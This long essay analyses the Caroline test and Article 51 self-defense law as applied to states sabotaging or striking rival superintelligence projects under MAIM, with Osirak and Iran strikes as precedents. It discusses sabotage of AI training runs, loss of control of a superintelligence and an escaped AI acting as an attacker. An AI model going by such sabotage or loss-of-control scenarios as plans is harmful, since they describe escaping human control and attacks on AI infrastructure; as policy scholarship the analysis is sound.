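# The Caroline Test of Anticipatory Self-Defense and Strikes on Rival AI Projects

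## What is the Caroline test, and how far is it law today?

Lawyers usually start from the Caroline test when they ask whether a state may use force before anyone has attacked it. The test comes from a dispute over an American steamboat that British forces burned in 1837. It matters to AI policy because under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence proposal from 2025, states would sabotage or even strike a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They might well do so before the rival had attacked anyone.

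### The raid and the letters

Late in 1837 the militia put down a short uprising in Upper Canada, now Ontario, and the rebels fled across the border to New York State. Their leader, William Lyon Mackenzie, then proclaimed a Canadian republic on Navy Island, in the Niagara River. According to the British account in *The Diplomatic and Official Papers of Daniel Webster, While Secretary of State* (1848), the rebels and their American recruits occupied the island on December 16. By December 29 they had several hundred men and twelve cannon and were firing on people on the Canadian shore. The American steamer Caroline ferried men and supplies to them, as Suzanne Raine recounts in *The rights and wrongs of self-defence* (Engelsberg Ideas). President John Tyler later told Congress that its owner was most probably just carrying passengers for profit.

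On the night of December 29, a British party set out to seize the steamer. The men expected to find it at Navy Island, in British territory, but it was across the water at Schlosser, New York. They boarded it there, set it on fire and sent it toward Niagara Falls. Amos Durfee, an American, died in the attack.

Three years later New York arrested Alexander McLeod, a Canadian, for arson and murder. McLeod had boasted there of taking part in the raid, though a speaker in the House of Commons believed the boasts untrue (Hansard, August 26, 1841). Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, demanded McLeod's release, arguing that the raid was a public act in defense of British territory and that no foreign court could try men for carrying out their government's orders. Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, warned that an execution would mean immediate war. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary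 of State, accepted Fox's argument about individuals, and a jury eventually acquitted McLeod. The two governments still disagreed about the raid itself.

In his letter to Fox of April 24, 1841, Webster said Britain had to prove two things. The first was a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." The second was that its men had done nothing "unreasonable or excessive," because an act that necessity justifies must be "limited by that necessity, and kept clearly within it." Lawyers now call these requirements necessity (no adequate peaceful alternative exists) and proportionality (the force is no more than defense requires). The Columbus Times of Georgia printed the same words on June 17, 1841 (a copy is in Georgia Historic Newspapers), so the common modern variant, "no moment of deliberation," is a misquotation.

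Webster's letter also required Britain to show that warning the people on board would have been impracticable or useless, that the raiders could not have waited for daylight or told the innocent from the guilty, and that seizing and holding the vessel would not have been enough. Webster did not believe Britain could show any of this.

Lord Ashburton, whom Britain had sent to Washington to settle this and other disputes, replied on July 28, 1842. He accepted the standard and argued that the raid met it. He said the rebels' cannon were already firing, protests had achieved nothing, and an American militia regiment on a neighboring island had watched without interfering. He asked how long you must wait for the authorities when a man with a long weapon is striking you down from ground you have no right to enter. The commander, he wrote, discovered that the steamer lay on the American side only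 as he rounded the island, so he had no time to deliberate. Ashburton also said the raiders chose the night to spare lives and burned the ship because the current was too strong for them to carry her off. He nonetheless admitted "a violation of territory" and regretted that Britain had not explained and apologized at once.

Webster answered on August 6 that the two governments agreed on the principles and differed only over whether the facts fitted them. Tyler accepted the British assurances and dropped the complaint. Neither side conceded on the facts, so although they agreed on the test's wording, they had no agreed example of a case that passes it.

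### A doubtful precedent for striking first

The affair is an uncertain precedent for anticipatory force because the rebels had already invaded Canada and had cannon on Navy Island. *The case of Alexander McLeod* stresses that the island has been Canadian territory since 1783, a fact important to the British justification. O'Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, draws on a history of the affair by the Canadian law professor Craig Forcese and suggests that the raid may be better described as a response to an attack in progress. On that view, Britain was already under fire, and the hard question in 1837 was whether it could cross into a country whose government had not attacked it.

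The objection is factually sound, but burning the steamer was also partly a way to prevent later attacks, since Ashburton stressed that it was adding to the rebels' numbers and arms by the hour. Deeks (2015), in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, observes that all self-defense is partly preventive, because force after a completed attack is necessary only if the attacker is able and willing to strike again.

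The formula's authority comes less from the raid than from later lawyers' use of it. Britain invoked the doctrine in the Fur Seal Arbitration of 1893, according to an article in JUSTICE (2026), and the war crimes tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo cited it after the Second World War. Even the tribunals give it less support than they seem to because, as O'Meara points out, they applied the law as it stood before the United Nations Charter and judged individuals, not states.

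### What the UN Charter changed

States began to accept legal limits on their use of force only at the start of the twentieth century (Graham 2024, *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law*). Webster and Ashburton were therefore arguing about an exception to respect for a neighbor's territory, at a time when no general ban on force existed. The UN Charter introduced one in 1945. Article 2(4) bars member states from using or threatening force against another country's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any way that conflicts with the UN's purposes.

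The Charter's ban on force has two exceptions. The Security Council may authorize force, and Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held that only the gravest uses of force qualify as armed attacks. A state can therefore suffer unlawful force without having the right to respond with force.

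Lawyers disagree about whether Article 51 allows self-defense before an attack. Some read "if an armed attack occurs" to mean that the right begins with an attack. Others stress the word "inherent" and reply that the Charter merely preserves an existing right, which must have the same scope as before 1945, including Webster's standard. The British lawyer Derek Bowett, whom JUSTICE quotes, argued in 1958 that this older right had always covered imminent attacks, and that with modern weapons a first blow might destroy a state's capacity to resist at all. Customary international law, which develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires or permits it, may also have come to allow force against imminent attacks since 1945. O'Meara finds credible arguments on both sides.

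Much of the dispute depends on the difference between anticipatory self-defense and preventive force. Anticipatory self-defense is force against an armed attack that is imminent but has not begun. Preventive force is force against a danger that is not yet imminent but may arise later. The labels in the literature are inconsistent. O'Meara uses "pre-emptive" for force against imminent attacks, Deeks uses it for a category between anticipatory and preventive force, and the US government used it in 2002 for a doctrine that most lawyers class as preventive. It is safer to ask how close and how definite the attack was than to rely on the label.

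### Five readings of when a state may act

Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup, three leading international lawyers of the last century, read Article 51 literally, as barring force in self-defense before an attack occurs. A clear rule is harder to abuse than a vague one, and it keeps threats before the Security Council while there is still time to deal with them. The best argument for the rule, among those that Deeks collects, is that if both sides may strike first, each has a reason to do so before the other does, and the permission itself becomes a cause of war. Yet Brownlie conceded that a state may sometimes use force against apparently offensive operations before they have resulted in an attack, which partly abandons the rule. The literal reading now appears to be a minority view.

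**Strict Caroline** lets a threatened state use force if an attack is imminent, nothing else would deflect it and the response is proportionate. A UN High-Level Panel on security threats took this position in 2004. Imminent here means close in time, and the defender must be virtually certain who will attack, when and where, as when an enemy is about to launch missiles. Matthew Waxman, an American law professor, gives the best reason for this requirement. Waiting until a specific attack is about to occur pushes the defender to try everything short of force, and it reduces mistakes because the adversary is more likely to have revealed its real intentions by then. Several scholars treat Israel's attack on Egypt's air force in 1967 as the classic case, since Egypt had massed its forces on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran. According to Deeks, the political scientist Michael Doyle complains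 that hardly any use of force in history meets the test.

**Imminence judged by context.** In 2012 the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem published a set of principles on self-defense against armed groups such as terrorist organizations. They treat imminence as a judgment on all the circumstances, and name five in particular:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity
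- its likely scale and the harm it would do
- whether the defender will have later chances to act effectively with less harm to bystanders

A state need not know where an attack will occur or exactly what form it will take, as long as it has a reasonable and objective basis for its conclusion.

Supporters of this approach argue that some attackers give no usable warning. Terrorists do not mass on a border, and a state that waits for proof of when they will attack may lose its only chance to stop them. Deeks describes a wider school of thought that would let a state act in the "last window of opportunity" against an adversary with both the intent and the capacity to attack. In her example, a state with concrete intelligence that another state is about to give nuclear weapons to a terrorist group could destroy the storage site, but a general worry that such a transfer might happen someday would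 not be enough.

Britain, the United States and Australia have all adopted Bethlehem's factors. Britain had already claimed that an attack was imminent to justify an August 2015 drone strike in Syria, which killed Reyaad Khan, a British citizen it accused of planning and directing attacks on the United Kingdom. Three states are too few to make a customary rule by themselves, and O'Meara notes that nobody has said how much weight each factor carries or whether factors devised for armed groups also apply between states. An adversary's intent is usually secret, so the case for imminence will rest on fragmentary intelligence that outsiders cannot check. Raine, in the Engelsberg Ideas essay, adds that a threat can hardly be imminent perpetually, though states in a long feud are tempted to claim that it is.

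**Imminence as one factor within necessity.** Thomas Oakley, a retired US military lawyer, goes further in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026), arguing that lawyers have misread Webster, whose subject was necessity, and that imminence is only one consideration in judging it. Webster's text gives this some support because "instant" describes the necessity of self-defense, not the attack, as O'Meara also observes. Oakley replaces imminence with three conditions. The adversary must threaten or commit an armed attack, or something tantamount to one; alternatives to force must have failed or be impracticable; and competent intelligence must show that force is presently required to protect national security.

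The best argument for this reading is that the window for acting may close. Oakley imagines a state that is building weapons so fast that it will soon reach "strategic immunity," the point at which attacking it would bring unacceptable losses. The state is not about to attack, but waiting would permanently remove the option of striking it. Oakley discusses weapons programs and does not mention AI. But the three conditions can be met long before anyone has decided to attack, and Oakley himself calls the closing-window argument "the logic of preventive self-defense." O'Meara agrees that contextual imminence is necessity under another name but sets a different limit: force must be the only reasonable way to counter a positively identified future attack, and a latent threat never qualifies, however grave.

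**The preventive doctrine.** The US National Security Strategy of 2002 claimed a right to act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of an enemy's attack. The Bush administration had terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction in mind. Its best argument was that such an attack might come with little or no notice and do so much damage that a state which waited for clear signs could no longer defend itself. But a state that does not know when or where an attack will come often does not know whether it will come at all. The High-Level Panel answered that a government with good evidence for preventive action should take that evidence to the Security Council.

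States have mostly sided with the panel. Britain and the Non-Aligned Movement, which represents more than half of the world's states, have explicitly rejected preventive force. Many states had condemned Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor partly because it looked preventive. By 2016 even the United States appeared to have returned to requiring an imminent attack.

### What remains undecided

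Most scholars now accept some right to use force against an imminent attack, usually in terms close to Webster's. It is less clear how many states do. O'Meara lists Estonia, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands and Turkey among those that have recently asserted or recognized such a right. Other states still oppose any use of force before an attack, and O'Meara concludes that state practice does not yet establish the right as law.

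The International Court of Justice has not settled the matter either. In the *Nicaragua* case, as Wilmshurst (2005) notes, it expressly left open whether a state may lawfully respond to the threat of an imminent attack, because neither party had raised the point. It left the question open again in 2005, in *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda*. No judgment of the Court therefore confirms that states kept the right to act first under the Caroline test after the Charter, and none defines imminence. The 2005 judgment added that Article 51 does not let a state use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the terms of that article. O'Meara reads this as implicitly rejecting preventive force. It is also hard to reconcile with Oakley's third condition, which concerns what national security requires.

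## Would a rival's superintelligence project meet the test?

Most of the five readings begin with an attack that somebody intends to make. Building a superintelligence is not itself an attack, so a claim of self-defense against a rival's project depends on what its owner or the system would do afterwards.

### What MAIM describes

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states have a reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project whether or not the builder keeps control of it. According to the paper, a state with sole possession of superintelligence could speed up all its military research. It might learn to locate every enemy nuclear submarine, or build missile defenses good enough to stop retaliation, which would leave its rivals at its mercy. If the builder lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger.

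*Superintelligence Strategy* gives an intelligence recursion as its main example of what states should deter. In an intelligence recursion, AI systems build their successors through fully autonomous AI research. The paper describes a scenario with 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the overall speedup were only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

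Rivals would respond with "maiming attacks," which *Superintelligence Strategy* lists in order of escalation. The first step is espionage against developers' messages, devices and buildings. Next comes covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often, and then open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants. Physical attacks such as missile strikes follow, though the paper describes them as probably unnecessary. The last step is broader hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

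Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They say they are describing a dynamic, as Cold War analysts described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. But they also advise states to improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack and to make their readiness to do so common knowledge. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the prediction that rivals will behave this way from the recommendation that they should keep the arrangement stable. The recommendation needs a legal defense more than the prediction does, because governments that follow it would be preparing attacks they may have to carry out.

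### The self-defense argument

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, come closest to offering that defense. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND had called threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression." They see the state seeking total dominance as the coercive one, and argue that its pursuit of dominance "can be considered an act of war," while its rivals are trying to preserve some balance of power. They expect powerful states to see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence.

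The argument deserves to be taken seriously because states can live with most military disadvantages, but this one might be total and permanent. Assurances would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, and Delaney adds that ordinary international pressure could no longer make the owner keep its promise. A right of self-defense is of little use if it begins only after a state has lost the means to defend itself. Bowett made much the same point about modern weapons in 1958.

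Article 51 of the Charter, however, refers to an armed attack, not an "act of war." Hendrycks and Khoja make a strategic argument and do not mention Webster's standard. No lawyer appears to have applied the Caroline test to MAIM by name. Lawyers who write about AI and the law on resort to force have mostly addressed other questions. Roscini's *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (2026) considers AI as an aid to deciding whether self-defense is necessary and proportionate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, in the same volume of International Law Studies, examines the role of intention in that prohibition. The closest in subject is an October 2026 post by Future of Citizenship, *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, about how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI. Applying Webster's requirements to MAIM therefore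 extends them to a case that his interpreters have barely discussed.

### Is anyone about to attack?

States routinely develop weapons in peacetime, and doing so does not normally entitle their neighbors to bomb them. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that the law concentrates on how wars start and how states fight them, and so neglects the peacetime preparations, including work on AI, that shape later conflicts. He may be right that the law should cover preparation, but as long as it does not, a threatened state has to identify an attack that the preparation is for.

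The most likely attack is one by the superintelligence's owner to keep its lead. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, might lead to war. They judge the probability low in absolute terms, but think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from gaining one. This gives the rival's fear some basis, but it is a forecast about states in general, and self-defense requires evidence about the particular state that owns the superintelligence.

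Analysts also disagree about whether dominance would follow. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Delaney notes that states could isolate nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an imperfect first strike might leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power. If these analysts are right, a rival's success would be alarming but would not amount to an attack on anyone's survival.

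Intent is even harder to show. Hendrycks and Khoja infer the threat from capability alone, on the grounds that nobody can trust the owner. Yet even the "last window" school that Deeks describes requires an adversary with both the capacity and the intent to attack. A state can have the capacity without the intent. Delaney points out that a state with a decisive advantage might find that it would lose more than it gained by disempowering its rival, for example through lost trade or the risk to its own cities. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) sets out a strategy under which the United States would choose not to pose an existential threat to its adversaries even if it had very powerful AI.

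A rival may reasonably doubt such a promise. But Webster put the burden of proof on the state that used force, and that state cannot meet it merely by showing that the builder failed to prove itself harmless. An announced plan to use superintelligence against another country would be stronger evidence. Even an openly declared bid for supremacy would not amount to such a plan, since a government may hope to become supreme through economic growth or unmatched research.

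### How soon, and what else could a state try?

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of superintelligence, objected that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most projections, superintelligence would take months to years to produce, which would leave rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" it. This is a good answer about deterrence, but it weakens the claim of self-defense, because a government with that much time also has time to deliberate, and Webster required a necessity that left no moment for deliberation.

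Faster recursive self-improvement would not make the self-defense claim succeed either. The danger would be closer, but the rival might not notice until it was too late to act. Delaney sees a tradeoff: if progress is too fast, the rival is caught unawares, but if it is too slow, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage.

The best reply is that the last chance to act may come long before the harm. Once a superintelligence exists, it might detect every attempt at sabotage, or its owner might be able to retaliate overwhelmingly. A rule based only on how soon an attack will come would then forbid defense until it was too late. This is a strong objection to strict Caroline, and it is why, on the contextual reading, it matters whether the defender will have later opportunities to act.

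It does not, however, justify a strike on the day a recursion begins. The defender must show that its window really is closing, and "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, suggests that it would close slowly. Burying a large data center, it says, could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, would push the total cost into the several hundreds of billions of dollars, and would still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff. Uncertainty helps the defender's case somewhat, because a state that cannot tell whether it has three months or thirty cannot wait for the last safe date. It may therefore leave a margin, but it must still try measures short of force first.

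A state threatened by a rival's project would have many alternatives to try before using force. CNAS reports that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. Export controls that achieved this would delay the project without force. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections in which an AI verifier would report only whether a facility was creating destabilizing models. The threatened state might also catch up by its own efforts or by stealing the model, though Delaney warns that a country short of chips might not be able to compete even then. The Security Council is less promising, because the United States, China and Russia can each veto a resolution against themselves.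 Necessity does not require a state to try remedies that are bound to fail, but the state must have grounds for thinking they would fail.

The ladder includes options less forceful than a missile strike. Webster asked why the British could not have seized and held the Caroline instead of burning it. A state that fired missiles at a data center would likewise have to explain why a cyberattack on the training run would not have been enough.

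A strike would also have to account for the people who use the data center's services. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend placing large AI data centers far from cities and distinguishing dangerous projects from facilities that merely serve consumers. Remote siting protects the neighbors, but not distant customers who depend on the same machines. After Iran struck Amazon data centers, the online law journal Just Security stressed how important such facilities are to civilian society. Wider civilian use strengthens the case for disabling only the recursion and makes destroying the site harder to defend.

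### What evidence could a state have?

Any such decision would depend on intelligence, and Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it would be good enough. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest to watch but may be poor guides to progress, since new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter as much. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised senior American officials with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its US competitors. Progress may also come in bursts that outpace monitoring, and it may be spread across many laboratories. The spying needed to track progress can look like an attempt to steal the technology, which raises tensions.

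Arnold describes a plausible mistake in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that China is racing ahead in AI, and sabotages the project, when China was actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong.

Better monitoring would reduce such errors and could show how capable a project was, but it could not show whether a government planned to attack anyone. Egypt's massed troops in 1967 were evidence of both capability and intent, while a training run is evidence only of capability. The same run might produce medicines, weapons or both.

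Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if a rival ignored demands for transparency, refused to negotiate and hardened its project despite milder acts of sabotage, other states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions." This inference is weak, because a country whose data centers are repeatedly sabotaged has a defensive reason to protect them. Its refusal to negotiate is better evidence of necessity than of intent, because it shows that peaceful means have failed.

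Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side expects the other to strike on thin evidence and so decides to strike first. Defenders of the literal reading of Article 51 worried about the same danger.

### When nobody intends an attack

Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control the likely result of a full-speed recursion, and Hendrycks and Khoja add that even the builder's allies would have good reason for grave concern. The harm could exceed that of any war. But no government would intend to lose control, and the right of self-defense is a right to respond to an armed attack. An accident is not an armed attack, however catastrophic, and it is difficult to see how a government's recklessness alone could make it one.

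If an escaped AI had already begun to do serious damage, the AI itself might count as the attacker. The Caroline would offer a partial parallel, since Britain acted against rebels operating from a country whose government had not attacked it, and Bethlehem's principles also concern attackers that are not states. But rebels and terrorist organizations are groups of people with aims that others can discover, and it is an open question whether software acting on its own could commit an armed attack in the legal sense. The parallel also helps only once the system exists. Before that, a strike would target a government that was taking a terrible risk, and only Oakley's phrase about something "tantamount" to an armed attack seems wide enough to cover that.

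### A treaty with a different trigger

One proposal would avoid these problems by changing what has to be imminent. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, carries a draft treaty to ban the development of superintelligence. Article XII of the draft invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter and states that developing superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party. A party could take "Protective Actions," from cyber sabotage to the military destruction of AI hardware, if it had credible evidence that someone was conducting prohibited development or "imminently intends to conduct" it.

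The trigger is therefore imminent development rather than an imminent attack. Hostile intent is irrelevant, so the article covers loss of control as well as a bid for dominance. Otherwise, the article stays close to Webster. Protective Actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and except in emergencies a party must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The party must also publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop.

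In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the drafters call themselves "not well-versed in international law" and offer the text only as an illustration. Citing Article 51 of the UN Charter does not change what that article permits, and under Article 103, members' Charter obligations prevail over any conflicting treaty. Article XII of the draft might still work in practice among the parties, because they would have agreed in advance not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it.

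The draft expressly allows action against states outside the treaty, but a treaty cannot bind a state that has not accepted it. A non-party would keep the protection of Article 2(4) and its own right of self-defense, and would have made no promise not to retaliate. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, argues that few leaders would want to test a determined coalition of, for example, the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. MIRI's own proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), similarly predicts that a coalition led by the United States and China could suppress dangerous development elsewhere. Both are predictions about power, and neither establishes a legal right to use force. Such a coalition could, however, act lawfully through the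 Security Council. Four of the six countries on the website's list hold vetoes there, and if France, the remaining permanent member, did not object, the Council could authorize force against a non-party without stretching the meaning of self-defense.

### One case under the five readings

Governments may have to make these judgments without a treaty. CNAS advises American policymakers to run an exercise on when and how they might intervene to keep China from building AGI. The advice is only to rehearse the decision, and the same list of recommendations calls for diplomatic channels with China. The exercise would not be easy to design, since CNAS also warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable. AGI is also less advanced than superintelligence, so any attack would probably be more remote.

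Such an exercise might use the following invented case. State A has begun a recursion. State B's intelligence agencies believe that superintelligence is nine months away and that they could still disable the project at any time in the next six months. A has declared no hostile intent. Its data center also runs everyday services for four million people, and B is considering a missile strike. In a second version, with all else the same, B obtains credible intelligence that A will use AI systems already running in that data center to disable B's nuclear forces within days.

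| Reading | Nine months away, no declared hostile intent | Credible plan to disarm B within days |
|---|---|---|
| Literal Article 51 | Unlawful: no attack has occurred | Unlawful until the attack begins, unless Brownlie's exception for operations already under way applies |
| Strict Caroline | Unlawful: no attack is close | Lawful if nothing less would stop the attack |
| Imminence judged by context | Unlawful for now: the possible harm is vast, but B has no evidence of intent and six months in which to act | Lawful on the same condition |
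| Imminence as one factor within necessity | Probably unlawful: B has not exhausted the alternatives, and a recursion may not be "tantamount" to an armed attack | Lawful on the same condition |
| Preventive doctrine | Arguably lawful, though most states reject the doctrine | Lawful |

The new evidence of a planned attack changes three verdicts, although A is no closer to superintelligence than before. B would still have to target the systems that would carry out the attack and do no more damage than disabling them required. If A could run the operation from another site, destroying this one would not be necessary, because it would not stop the attack.

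The fourth reading gives the least stable answer in the original case. If five months pass and talks, export controls and cyberattacks all fail, B faces something like the closing window Oakley describes. His conditions might then permit a strike with no evidence that A means to attack, if a bid for total dominance counts as tantamount to an armed attack.

Suppose A will complete superintelligence in nine months and intends to disarm B within days of doing so. A strict reading of the Caroline test would still forbid B from striking today, because the attack would be months away. Lawyers who favor the "last window of opportunity" standard would have evidence of intent, but they would have to decide whether a capacity that A is still building counts as a capacity to attack.

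## What do attacks on nuclear programs and data centers show about imminence?

No state has openly attacked a rival to stop it from building superintelligence, so the closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programs. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts." They concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to "adapt to strategic realities" and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. In their view, once security officials understand the danger, states should find it easy to justify sabotage to their own citizens and to other governments.

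The Cold War example supports MAIM less than it seems to, because a threat to retaliate is a threat to use force after an armed attack, which is when Article 51 most clearly applies. MAIM depends on a right to act before an armed attack.

### How practice changes the law

The norms that adapt could be political attitudes, which sometimes shift within months, or legal rules, which are harder to change. Customary law changes only if states believe their practice is lawful, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), the International Court of Justice looked for practice that was extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states that the rule would affect most. Protests by other governments are evidence against a new rule, and their silence can be evidence for it if the situation called for a response.

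In *Nicaragua*, the Court added that when a state breaks a rule but defends its conduct by claiming an exception within the rule, that defense confirms the rule. An attacker that calls a threat imminent therefore supports the requirement of imminence, even if its claim is false. But if other states keep accepting weak claims, "imminent" may gradually come to mean less. Article 51 is also part of a treaty, and later practice affects how lawyers read a treaty only if it shows that the parties agree on what the text means.

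A strike does little to change the law if the attacking state offers no legal justification for it. Few governments protested when Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, but Israel did not admit the attack until 2018, so for more than a decade other states had no legal claim to accept.

### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel told the Security Council that it had exercised its inherent right of self-defense. It said that Iraq, which considered itself at war with Israel, intended to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons, and that diplomacy had failed. Israel justified the timing of the strike by the reactor's start-up date, not by an Iraqi attack. It said that Osirak would begin operating within weeks or months, and that bombing it after that would spread radioactive fallout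 over Baghdad.

This closing-window argument closely resembles the claim that a state must disable a superintelligence project before the system exists. The UN Security Council did not accept the argument. In *Security Council resolution 487 (1981)*, adopted 15 to 0 with the United States in favor, the Council strongly condemned the raid as a "clear violation of the Charter" and noted that Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

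The members did not all have the same reasons. Britain's ambassador told the Council that there had been no instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defense, which is nearly Webster's phrase. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, said her government found a violation only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Britain's reason would rule out any strike so far ahead of an attack, while Kirkpatrick's could allow one after diplomacy had failed. Her reason is closer to Oakley's view that imminence is just one consideration within necessity.

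A few lawyers defended the raid, including the American scholar Anthony D'Amato, who argued in 1983 that it did not breach Article 2(4) because Israel took no Iraqi territory and did not threaten Iraq's political independence. Most lawyers reject such a narrow reading because it would permit almost any brief bombing raid. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 made some people more sympathetic to Israel, but the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret and more determined weapons program. The legal question depends on what Israel could reasonably have known in 1981, so neither the invasion nor the later weapons program settles it. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, though, destroying one facility does not necessarily end a program.

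### Iran, June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and military leaders on June 13, 2025. The United States joined on June 22 by bombing three nuclear sites. Iran's position was more alarming than Iraq's had been because Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade, and had fired missiles directly at Israel twice in 2024.

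Israel said it faced an imminent threat to its existence and was acting as a last resort. It also presented the operation as part of an armed conflict that Iran had already begun, directly and through armed groups. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran might produce a weapon within months or a year. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defense with Israel, to destroy Iran's enrichment capacity and stop Iran from acquiring and using a nuclear weapon. Both governments were describing a weapon that Iran did not yet have, and the US Director of National Intelligence had testified in March that Iran was not building one.

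Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, concluded that Israel's attack on Iran was unlawful even on the broadest plausible view of anticipatory self-defense. He saw little evidence that Iran had irrevocably committed itself to attacking Israel with a nuclear weapon once it had one. By the same reasoning, most claims of self-defense for striking a rival's AI project would fail, because the rival must have committed itself to an attack as well as be capable of one.

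The most serious defense of Israel's June attack does not depend on imminence. The Israeli lawyers Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany suggested that lawyers might treat the attack as a new stage in an existing war. If so, Israel did not have to show that a fresh attack was about to happen, though it still had to meet the requirements of necessity and proportionality. But months had passed since the last direct exchange of fire, and if hostilities never lapse, two hostile states could attack each other whenever they liked. The argument also does not apply to a state whose AI rival has never attacked it.

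Other governments were divided. The G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. The BRICS group, which includes China, Russia, India and Brazil, condemned the strikes on Iran as a violation of international law. French President Emmanuel Macron said he shared the goal of keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, but that the American bombing had no legal basis.

### Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, on a much larger scale, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, the international lawyer Davit Khachatryan argues against the attack on the grounds that Iran was not attacking either country at the time and its earlier actions no longer amounted to a continuing attack. Two days earlier, a round of nuclear talks in Geneva had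 ended with both sides agreeing to continue. That timing especially weakens a claim of necessity, because it is hard to say that peaceful means had failed while negotiators were still using them.

Netanyahu said the aim was to "remove the existential threat" posed by Iran's government, and President Donald Trump called for regime change. But a threat can be existential without an attack being imminent. Replacing a government also goes far beyond what stopping a nuclear program would require, so the campaign has a proportionality problem even if one accepts the fear behind it.

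Khachatryan says that the illegality "is not in dispute," which is too strong. The attackers could argue more strongly than in 2025 that they were continuing an existing war, because the three states had fought each other openly eight months earlier. Allied governments were also reluctant to call the strikes unlawful. Britain, France and Germany issued a joint statement urging Iran to negotiate, and Australia's prime minister supported action to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon. Khachatryan fears that such responses legitimize a theory with "no limiting principle," under which a state may strike any neighbor that it alone believes might someday become dangerous.

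### Have the strikes loosened the test?

Reactions have changed since 1981, when a raid on one reactor brought unanimous condemnation. In 2026, several of America's allies gave carefully evasive responses to a far larger campaign. A government planning to strike a rival's AI project could reasonably expect some of its allies to stay quiet.

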